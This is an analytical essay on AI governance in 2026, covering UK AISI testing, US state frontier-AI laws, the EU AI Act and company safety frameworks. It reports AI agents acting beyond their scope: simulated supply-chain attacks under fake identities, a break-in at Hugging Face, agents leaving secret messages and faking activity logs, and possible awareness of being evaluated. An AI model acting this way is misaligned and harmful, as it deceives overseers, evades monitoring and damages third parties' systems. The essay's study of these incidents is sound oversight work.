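AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and it had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete legitimately, but an agent also misbehaved when it had everything it needed. The activity had started on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed.

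AISI published its account on 4 August and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. During the pause, OpenAI released its most capable model yet. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

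### The GPT-6 Astra result

That model was GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before its release on 3 September. This time the testers used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole environment, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. They turned off Astra's cyber classifiers and asked it only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation.

AISI published the results on 28 September 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people's systems rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, though it took fewer tests.

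In a typical run described in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026), Astra picked a project outside its task, wrote malicious code for it and submitted the code under fake identities, sometimes after making a few harmless contributions. It often asked for permission first. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes took as permission even when it had noted that no human wrote the message.

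Clearer instructions made completed attacks much less common. Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs (52%) of the ten scenarios most likely to provoke one. After AISI told it plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, it completed an attack in 4 of 49 runs (about 8%). With so few runs, the true rate under the clearer instructions could be anywhere from roughly 2% to 20%.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, had given a more reassuring picture. It called Astra better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In one OpenAI test, Sol took a forbidden shortcut in most runs and Astra never did. But a LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that in about half of Astra's runs, its written reasoning considered how someone would grade it.

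Astra could have distorted both results by recognising that it was being tested. It may have behaved well in OpenAI's test because it recognised an evaluation, and attacked in AISI's simulation because it recognised that nothing there was real. AISI called this the main limitation of its work. The 29.2% figure is therefore little evidence of how often Astra would attack real software with its filters on. The gap between Astra and Sol is more informative, unless Astra is better at recognising simulations.

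OpenAI knew of AISI's concerns before it released Astra, since its system card already reported malicious actions in up to 12% of runs where it was unclear whether the model could use the internet. It still released the model, with extra monitoring for misaligned behaviour. AISI's detailed report, with the higher figure, came out 25 days later.

AISI later tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into a simulated company network in which the designers had planted no weakness.

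### Seventeen days without early access

Britain's access to new models turned out to depend on the US government as well as on the companies. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both firms not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

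Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. They advise AISI to rely less on access and put more effort into other work, such as helping British testing firms and finding ways to trace what AI agents do. AISI has not asked for more power. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which AISI published the day after the Telegraph reported that access was back, says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

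### Verdicts on capacity and authority

A checkable prediction about technical capacity is that by December 2026 at least one government institute would be testing leading companies' models before release and finding serious problems in them. AISI did this, and the doubts about hiring proved wrong in Britain. AISI's own incident was a failure of caution, but its staff caught it, investigated it and published the details within a week. If the prediction is taken to cover both governments, it was only partly borne out, because CAISI has been silent since June and its recent work can't be judged.

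The prediction about authority was that by the same date an institute would have a legal right to see frontier models or the power to delay a release. It was not borne out in either country. The US government did restrict models in June, but Transformer reported that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers. If informal influence counts, the prediction was partly borne out for AISI, since developers list its findings in their system cards. Britain would need a new law to give AISI a right of access. The bill before Congress would write CAISI's existing role into law, which would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not oblige companies to act on its findings.

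## US state laws on frontier AI

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so American developers' binding safety duties come from state legislatures. California's SB 1047 was the first major attempt to create such duties. It never took effect, but it prompted some of the clearest predictions about what state laws would do.

### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure in President Biden's order, at a cost of more than $100 million. A model had to exceed both thresholds, so at a price of $50 million per 10²⁶ operations, the law would have covered only models trained with more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

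Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. The developer also had to take reasonable care that the model would not cause or enable a "critical harm". These harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could therefore follow its own protocol and still break the law if the protocol was careless.

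Opponents expected the bill to damage the industry. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li predicted that it would hold back open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker might have to switch off. According to Mission Local, eight members of Congress from California told Governor Gavin Newsom that the risks the bill was meant to address were "hypothetical".

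The final text reduced the problem Li raised but did not remove it. Developers would have had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, not copies that others had downloaded. But before releasing a model, they would also have had to consider what others might do with modified copies. Further training can remove a model's safeguards, so a company that published the weights of a very capable model might have struggled to show that it had taken reasonable care.

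Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large and expensive models (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The Office of Sen. Scott Wiener (2024) replied that AI companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

Some supporters of SB 1047 thought Newsom's veto had ended the matter. Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* began with "It's over", though it later allowed for a comeback. Newsom was already working with Li and other experts on a replacement policy, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

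### Four versions of a frontier law

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

The table shows New York's law as amended in March 2026. SB 1047's reporting deadline comes from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, and SB 53's maximum fine from the law firm O'Melveny. The Illinois details come from Latham & Watkins, Particle News and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

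| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | As in California | Frontier developers; audits apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care, follow a published safety protocol, be able to shut models down | Follow a published safety framework, publish a report with each new model, protect whistleblowers | Framework and reports as in California, plus registration with a state office | Disclose safety practices, protect whistleblowers |
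| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Liability | Attorney general could sue, including over harm a model caused | Attorney general can seek fines | State can seek fines | Attorney general can seek fines; no new right for private people to sue |
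| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Would have been January 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

For the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered, a penalty of 10% of the training cost would have been $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum of $1 million. Even for a developer just above SB 53's revenue threshold, $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's revenue.

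### What California gave up and Illinois restored

The biggest change between the two California bills was that the second dropped the duty of care. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer chooses what to promise in the framework, so a company that makes modest promises can comply easily. Tyler Johnston, whose group, the Midas Project, monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that under the law a company basically has to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

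California also dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the attorney general's right to read unredacted safety plans. It kept a threshold based on size, even though Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for covering only large models. His stated objection therefore can't fully explain why he vetoed that bill and signed the new one. In a useful addition, the new law requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

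Lawmakers made several of the cuts in the last weeks before SB 53 passed. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the July draft required companies to report the theft of model weights even if nobody had been hurt, but an amendment on 5 September limited this to thefts that led to injury or death. Lawmakers also removed independent audits, which Newsom's expert group had recommended, and lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million. Wiener's office told the newspaper it was unable to say who had wanted particular edits.

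New York weakened its bill too. The legislature's version had fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences and covered incidents that had not yet harmed anyone. It also required yearly audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and signed it only after lawmakers agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amended law as aligned with California's. But New York also lets a new state office write further rules, so the state can adjust its requirements without passing another bill.

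Illinois revived the yearly audit that SB 1047 would have required in California. Illinois auditors will check whether developers keep their own safety commitments, while SB 1047's auditors would also have judged whether those commitments were good enough to count as reasonable care. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by roughly two years. The audit dates match that estimate, since California's audits would have begun in January 2026 and Illinois's begin in January 2028.

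### The breach nobody had to report

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", an event that developers must report. Three of the definition's four categories apply only after someone has been harmed, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). These are theft or alteration of model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and an actual catastrophe. California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

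When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the fourth category could apply. It has several conditions, and an incident must meet them all:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
- The way it did so showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

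Arnold and Llerena thought it was arguable whether the agents had used deception, because public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The condition about tests was arguably met, because OpenAI had been testing hacking skill rather than deception. Arnold and Llerena considered the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told California lawmakers that the breach "did not meet the threshold". At the end of that month the research nonprofit METR and its partner Redwood Research published an investigation that found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings make it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive than it was when Snow spoke, but they do not settle the question of catastrophic risk.

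Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. Its definition was broader and included any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm because a model had acted on its own initiative or a technical control had failed, even if no one was hurt. But OpenAI could have disputed that one break-in raised the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI went further and said the bill could have helped prevent such incidents. That claim is harder to support, because the bill's ban on unreasonably risky uses exempted reasonable evaluations, and the agents escaped during an evaluation.

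In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI had come to agree that SB 53 was too narrow and wanted it to cover models still in training or evaluation. The company's proposal would apply to conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information, a description that closely matches the Hugging Face breach.

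In September Newsom signed SB 813, under which California will set standards for independent organisations that assess AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary, so developers do not have to take part.

### Washington tries to override the states

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute. A president cannot do so alone, and a federal agency can do so only with authority from Congress.

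Supporters of preemption argue that AI companies sell the same product everywhere and should have one set of rules. When Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz predicted in Fortune (2025) "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that start-ups could not afford to comply with. Opponents reply that preemption without a federal law to replace the state ones would leave the country with no rules at all.

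In May 2025, in the first serious attempt to block state AI laws, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years, without setting federal rules in their place. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were promoting similar language again in November, but it did not become law either.

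On 11 December 2025 President Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His executive order created a group of government lawyers whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws, and it made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act within days of the order.

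The federal pressure may have had some effect in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act concerned discrimination by automated systems, not catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado had already postponed the original act once, so the lawsuits may not be the only reason it was replaced. In July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to override state laws.

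In 2026 members of Congress began offering federal duties for AI developers in exchange for preemption of state laws. A House draft in June would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that a narrower bill taken from the draft, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. The Act would introduce national audits and incident reports and stop states from adding their own duties for developers in those areas.

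A Senate draft in September came closer to SB 1047. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and preemption of state laws.

The effect of federal preemption on Illinois depends on whether Congress sets a ceiling or a floor. Under a ceiling, states cannot require more than federal law does, so Illinois could lose its audits unless the federal bill had equivalent ones. A floor would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Courts would have to decide which laws are weaker, which is difficult when one law has a shorter deadline and another has stricter audits. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, called for a floor on 19 November.

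By December 2026, no federal attempt to preempt state AI laws had become a statute, and none had caused a state frontier law to lose force. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think this could bring a federal standard but doubt it will end the differences between states.

### SB 53's first year

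SB 53 covered only five companies when it passed, by the San Francisco Public Press's count: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Anthropic published a framework for complying with the law in December 2025, shortly before it took effect. But the law deserves limited credit for such documents, because the legislature found that they were already standard practice among major developers. Its main contribution was to make it illegal for a company to ignore its published framework.

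In February 2026, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had violated SB 53, which OpenAI denied. The attorney general's office declined to tell Fortune whether it was investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta did announce an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. No company is publicly known to have paid a fine under SB 53.

California has not published how many incidents developers have reported. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the law firm Fisher Phillips notes that the state has until 1 January 2027 to begin publishing anonymised summaries. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

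There is no public sign that any of the five companies has left California because of SB 53, and leaving might not have helped much. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York" (IRMI), so a company can avoid it only by giving up customers there. Lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

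### Verdicts on inaction, departures and a patchwork

The prediction that states would not act was wrong if it meant that no state would have binding safety duties for frontier developers in force by December 2026, because SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by then. The belief that Newsom's veto had ended the matter was also wrong. But if acting means, more strictly, having a law that forces companies to disclose an incident like the Hugging Face breach, pessimists were right, at least as California's officials interpret SB 53.

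By the same date, none of the five companies had left California, or withheld a model from it, because of SB 53. By that test, the prediction that state laws would drive developers away was wrong. This is little evidence about Kwon's warning, which concerned a bill with stricter duties and much larger fines. That bill was vetoed, so his forecast and Li's forecast about open models were never tested.

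McCune's prediction of a patchwork was partly borne out. Three states have frontier laws, and they differ on audits, deadlines and which office receives reports. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "emerging patchwork". But three laws are far fewer than 50, and the law firm Crowell & Moring concluded in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the states had "effectively created a national compliance standard". A developer that reports within 72 hours and pays for the Illinois audit will meet most of what the other two states require, and the start-ups McCune worried about fall below the $500 million revenue threshold for the heaviest duties. The similar laws also share a gap, because New York and Illinois copied the definition of an incident that failed to cover the Hugging Face breach. If McCune's prediction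 covers every kind of state AI law, including rules on discrimination and deepfakes, it was borne out.

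## The EU AI Act and frontier models

California officials decided that state law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI reported it to the European Union under the AI Act. The Act also lets EU regulators inspect a model, order its developer to make it safer, and take it off the market. California's regulators lack these powers.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The draft regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, such as social scoring by governments, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. The duties that applied to a system depended on its intended purpose. A language model that can write poems, contracts and malware has no single purpose, so the draft contained almost nothing about such models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add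 duties for every developer of what was then called a "foundation model".

### What people expected in 2023

In November 2023, with negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The start-ups Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue, and supporters of the rules warned that lobbying would get them removed from the law.

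Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. In June, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus warned in an open letter that the Act could push innovative companies and investors abroad.

Others expected the Act to influence AI products and laws outside the EU. The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for EU rules reaching other countries, either because companies find it cheaper to sell one version of a product everywhere or because governments copy the law. In a 2022 report, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung thought both kinds of influence were likely for parts of the Act.

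### The rules that passed

Negotiators agreed in December 2023 to keep binding rules for general-purpose AI models. All developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The tests must include attempts to make the models misbehave. The risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

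The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a tenth of the threshold in California's law. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts. Sending an alert requires a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

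Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Training would have passed the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through.

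A developer repeating that training run today would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so they will often know before training starts. Meta released the model in July 2024. The duties began in August 2025, and the Act gives models released before then until August 2027 to comply.

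The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. Developers that sign this chapter promise to write a safety framework, report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and send a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another way (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

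A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% limit applies when turnover is above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than California's maximum.

### Who signed, and what Europeans had to wait for

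OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the main Chinese developers signed that summer.

Some AI products reached Europeans late or not at all. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about four months after the US and UK, because Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU almost three months late, in February 2025. Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because it considered European regulation too unpredictable. Its licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still denied developers based in the EU the right to use the multimodal models.

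The AI Act does not explain most of these cases well, because its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Meta's main dispute with European regulators was about privacy law and its plan to train models on users' posts. The Act may have added to companies' caution, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the privacy rules. The most dramatic loss of access came in June 2026, when a US government order led to the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

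### What the omnibus postponed

By the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the Commission had become more worried about European competitiveness, and it dropped a planned AI liability law. That November it proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU technology law.

The AI part of the package postponed high-risk rules that the EU had planned since 2021. The rules for many high-risk uses moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The package left in place the duties for general-purpose models, which the EU had added after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026 as scheduled.

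### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office began enforcement with few specialists. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), far fewer than the technical staff of Britain's AISI. The office can also consult the 60-member Scientific Panel, which the Commission appointed in June (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

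The Commission took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent developers requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

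| Power | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request information | Used since August, with follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluate a model | None announced |
| Require safety measures | None announced |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Threatened in September |
| Fine a developer | None announced |

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

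A week later, a weakness in the reporting rule became clear. OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not an incident in May, when its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software. Independent security researchers made that incident public. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had looked for security flaws to exploit. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it, and suggested that OpenAI was interpreting this duty narrowly. The EU rule is still broader than California's in practice, because it produced a report on the Hugging Face breach, but both rules depend on the developer's judgement.

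In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

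Any such case will depend on whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Constantin's outlet or its sources that this exemption covers the incidents.

According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission's answer is that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This position is easiest to defend for a model that its developer later sells in Europe, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and hardest to defend for the unreleased research system that also took part in the Hugging Face attack.

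Even a recall might achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could say it had shut down the offending model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators consider requiring specific precautions, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners and researchers called for the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

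### What European experts thought likely

The importance of enforcement would not have surprised the experts surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025). The study ran a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that maps disagreements among experts, between April and June 2024. Of the 203 people invited, 29 took part. Most were academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks and campaign groups, and only three came from industry.

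The experts rated how desirable and how probable various developments were, on scales from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores.

| Development | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global AI governance by 2030 | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| New ways for citizens to take part in EU AI governance | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| A powerful, well-resourced AI Office within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The Act's risk-based approach copes with more capable models | 3.70 | 3.10 |
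| Severe safety restrictions on larger models in the next few years | 3.33 | 2.68 |
| EU rules drive companies, investors and workers elsewhere | 1.86 | 2.64 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 1.67 | 4.18 |

Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the experts considered the most desirable policies among the least likely. The two most desirable developments do have low probability scores, but most of the probability scores are close to 3, the neutral answer, so the experts were more uncertain than hopeless. They were much surer that AI would outpace governments, which 81% called likely or very likely.

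In the second round, 80% of respondents opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, including codes of practice for general-purpose models. Enforcement resources were the option most often rated important for keeping the EU's rules up to date, at 84%. A panel with more people from industry might have answered both questions differently.

### Verdicts on the 2023 forecasts

The Act kept its binding rules for general-purpose models, contrary to the prediction that lobbying would remove them. The rules remained in place after the omnibus and are now enforceable with fines, and Mistral signed the code of practice. A milder prediction, that lobbying would weaken the rules, was correct. Parliament had wanted every developer of a foundation model to reduce the model's risks, but the final Act gives that duty only to developers of systemic-risk models.

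No leading AI developer is publicly known to have left the EU because of the Act by December 2026, so the prediction about departures was not borne out. In the Delphi study, 46% thought such an exodus unlikely and 19% thought it likely. If withheld products count, the prediction was partly borne out, though privacy law explains much of the delay in releasing them. The executives' warning about investment is undecided, because nobody knows what investors would have done without the Act and many of the high-risk rules have yet to apply.

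The prediction of a Brussels effect was partly right, if judged by whether other countries had copied the Act's main features by the same date. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on high-impact uses and on models above a computing threshold, like the Act. But the US federal government moved away from binding rules, and Colorado replaced its 2024 law, which resembled the Act's approach to high-risk uses, with a weaker one. The prediction was wrong if judged by the stricter test of whether most major AI powers had copied the Act.

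## Companies' own safety frameworks

The laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks are based on an idea that companies had already tried. These frameworks are rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and called it a responsible scaling policy (RSP). OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

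### A promise in four steps

Anthropic (2026) describes its original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, which worked as follows:

1. The company names a capability threshold, such as a model's ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.
2. Staff test new models to see whether they have reached the threshold or come too close to rule it out.
3. If a model has, the company must have certain safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model's weights.
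4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company stops releasing or training such models until they are.

Without the fourth step, a framework is only a testing programme. Anthropic said in its early text that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

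Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, ASL-3 added defences against sophisticated criminals and terrorists, and the company left the higher levels largely undefined. OpenAI's framework has "High" and "Critical" thresholds, and Google DeepMind's has "critical capability levels".

### The October 2023 debate

A month after Anthropic published its policy, people who agreed that AI was dangerous were arguing about whether such policies would help. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the draft, was the most enthusiastic. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, so they should ask companies to write that condition into their policies. He expected companies to agree fairly easily, because the promise put only future profits at risk. Once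 most of them had agreed, he argued, governments could force the rest to follow.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped the research nonprofit METR develop the idea, gave it more qualified support. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him, but he thought that people who disagreed about the danger could still agree on conditions that would justify a pause. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. Paul Christiano, who later joined the US safety institute, guessed that a very good policy could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. Both said that regulation would still be necessary. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) accepted that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction could not reasonably be called "responsible".

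Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong* (2023) that the policies left out the basics of risk management. Campos pointed out that other dangerous industries first decide how much risk is acceptable. US regulators, for example, require reactor designs whose cores would suffer damage no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy called some dangers "unlikely" without saying whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand, so nobody could later show that it had been wrong.

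Campos also objected to what he called the "white knight clause", METR's suggestion that a company could let itself continue past a danger line if less careful rivals were racing ahead. He argued that every company thinks it is one of the careful ones, so the clause would excuse them all. He wanted companies to rename their policies "voluntary safety commitments" and to separately list the measures that would be sufficient. Other critics said the policies were safety-washing, because such policies might convince politicians that somebody had already made AI development safe.

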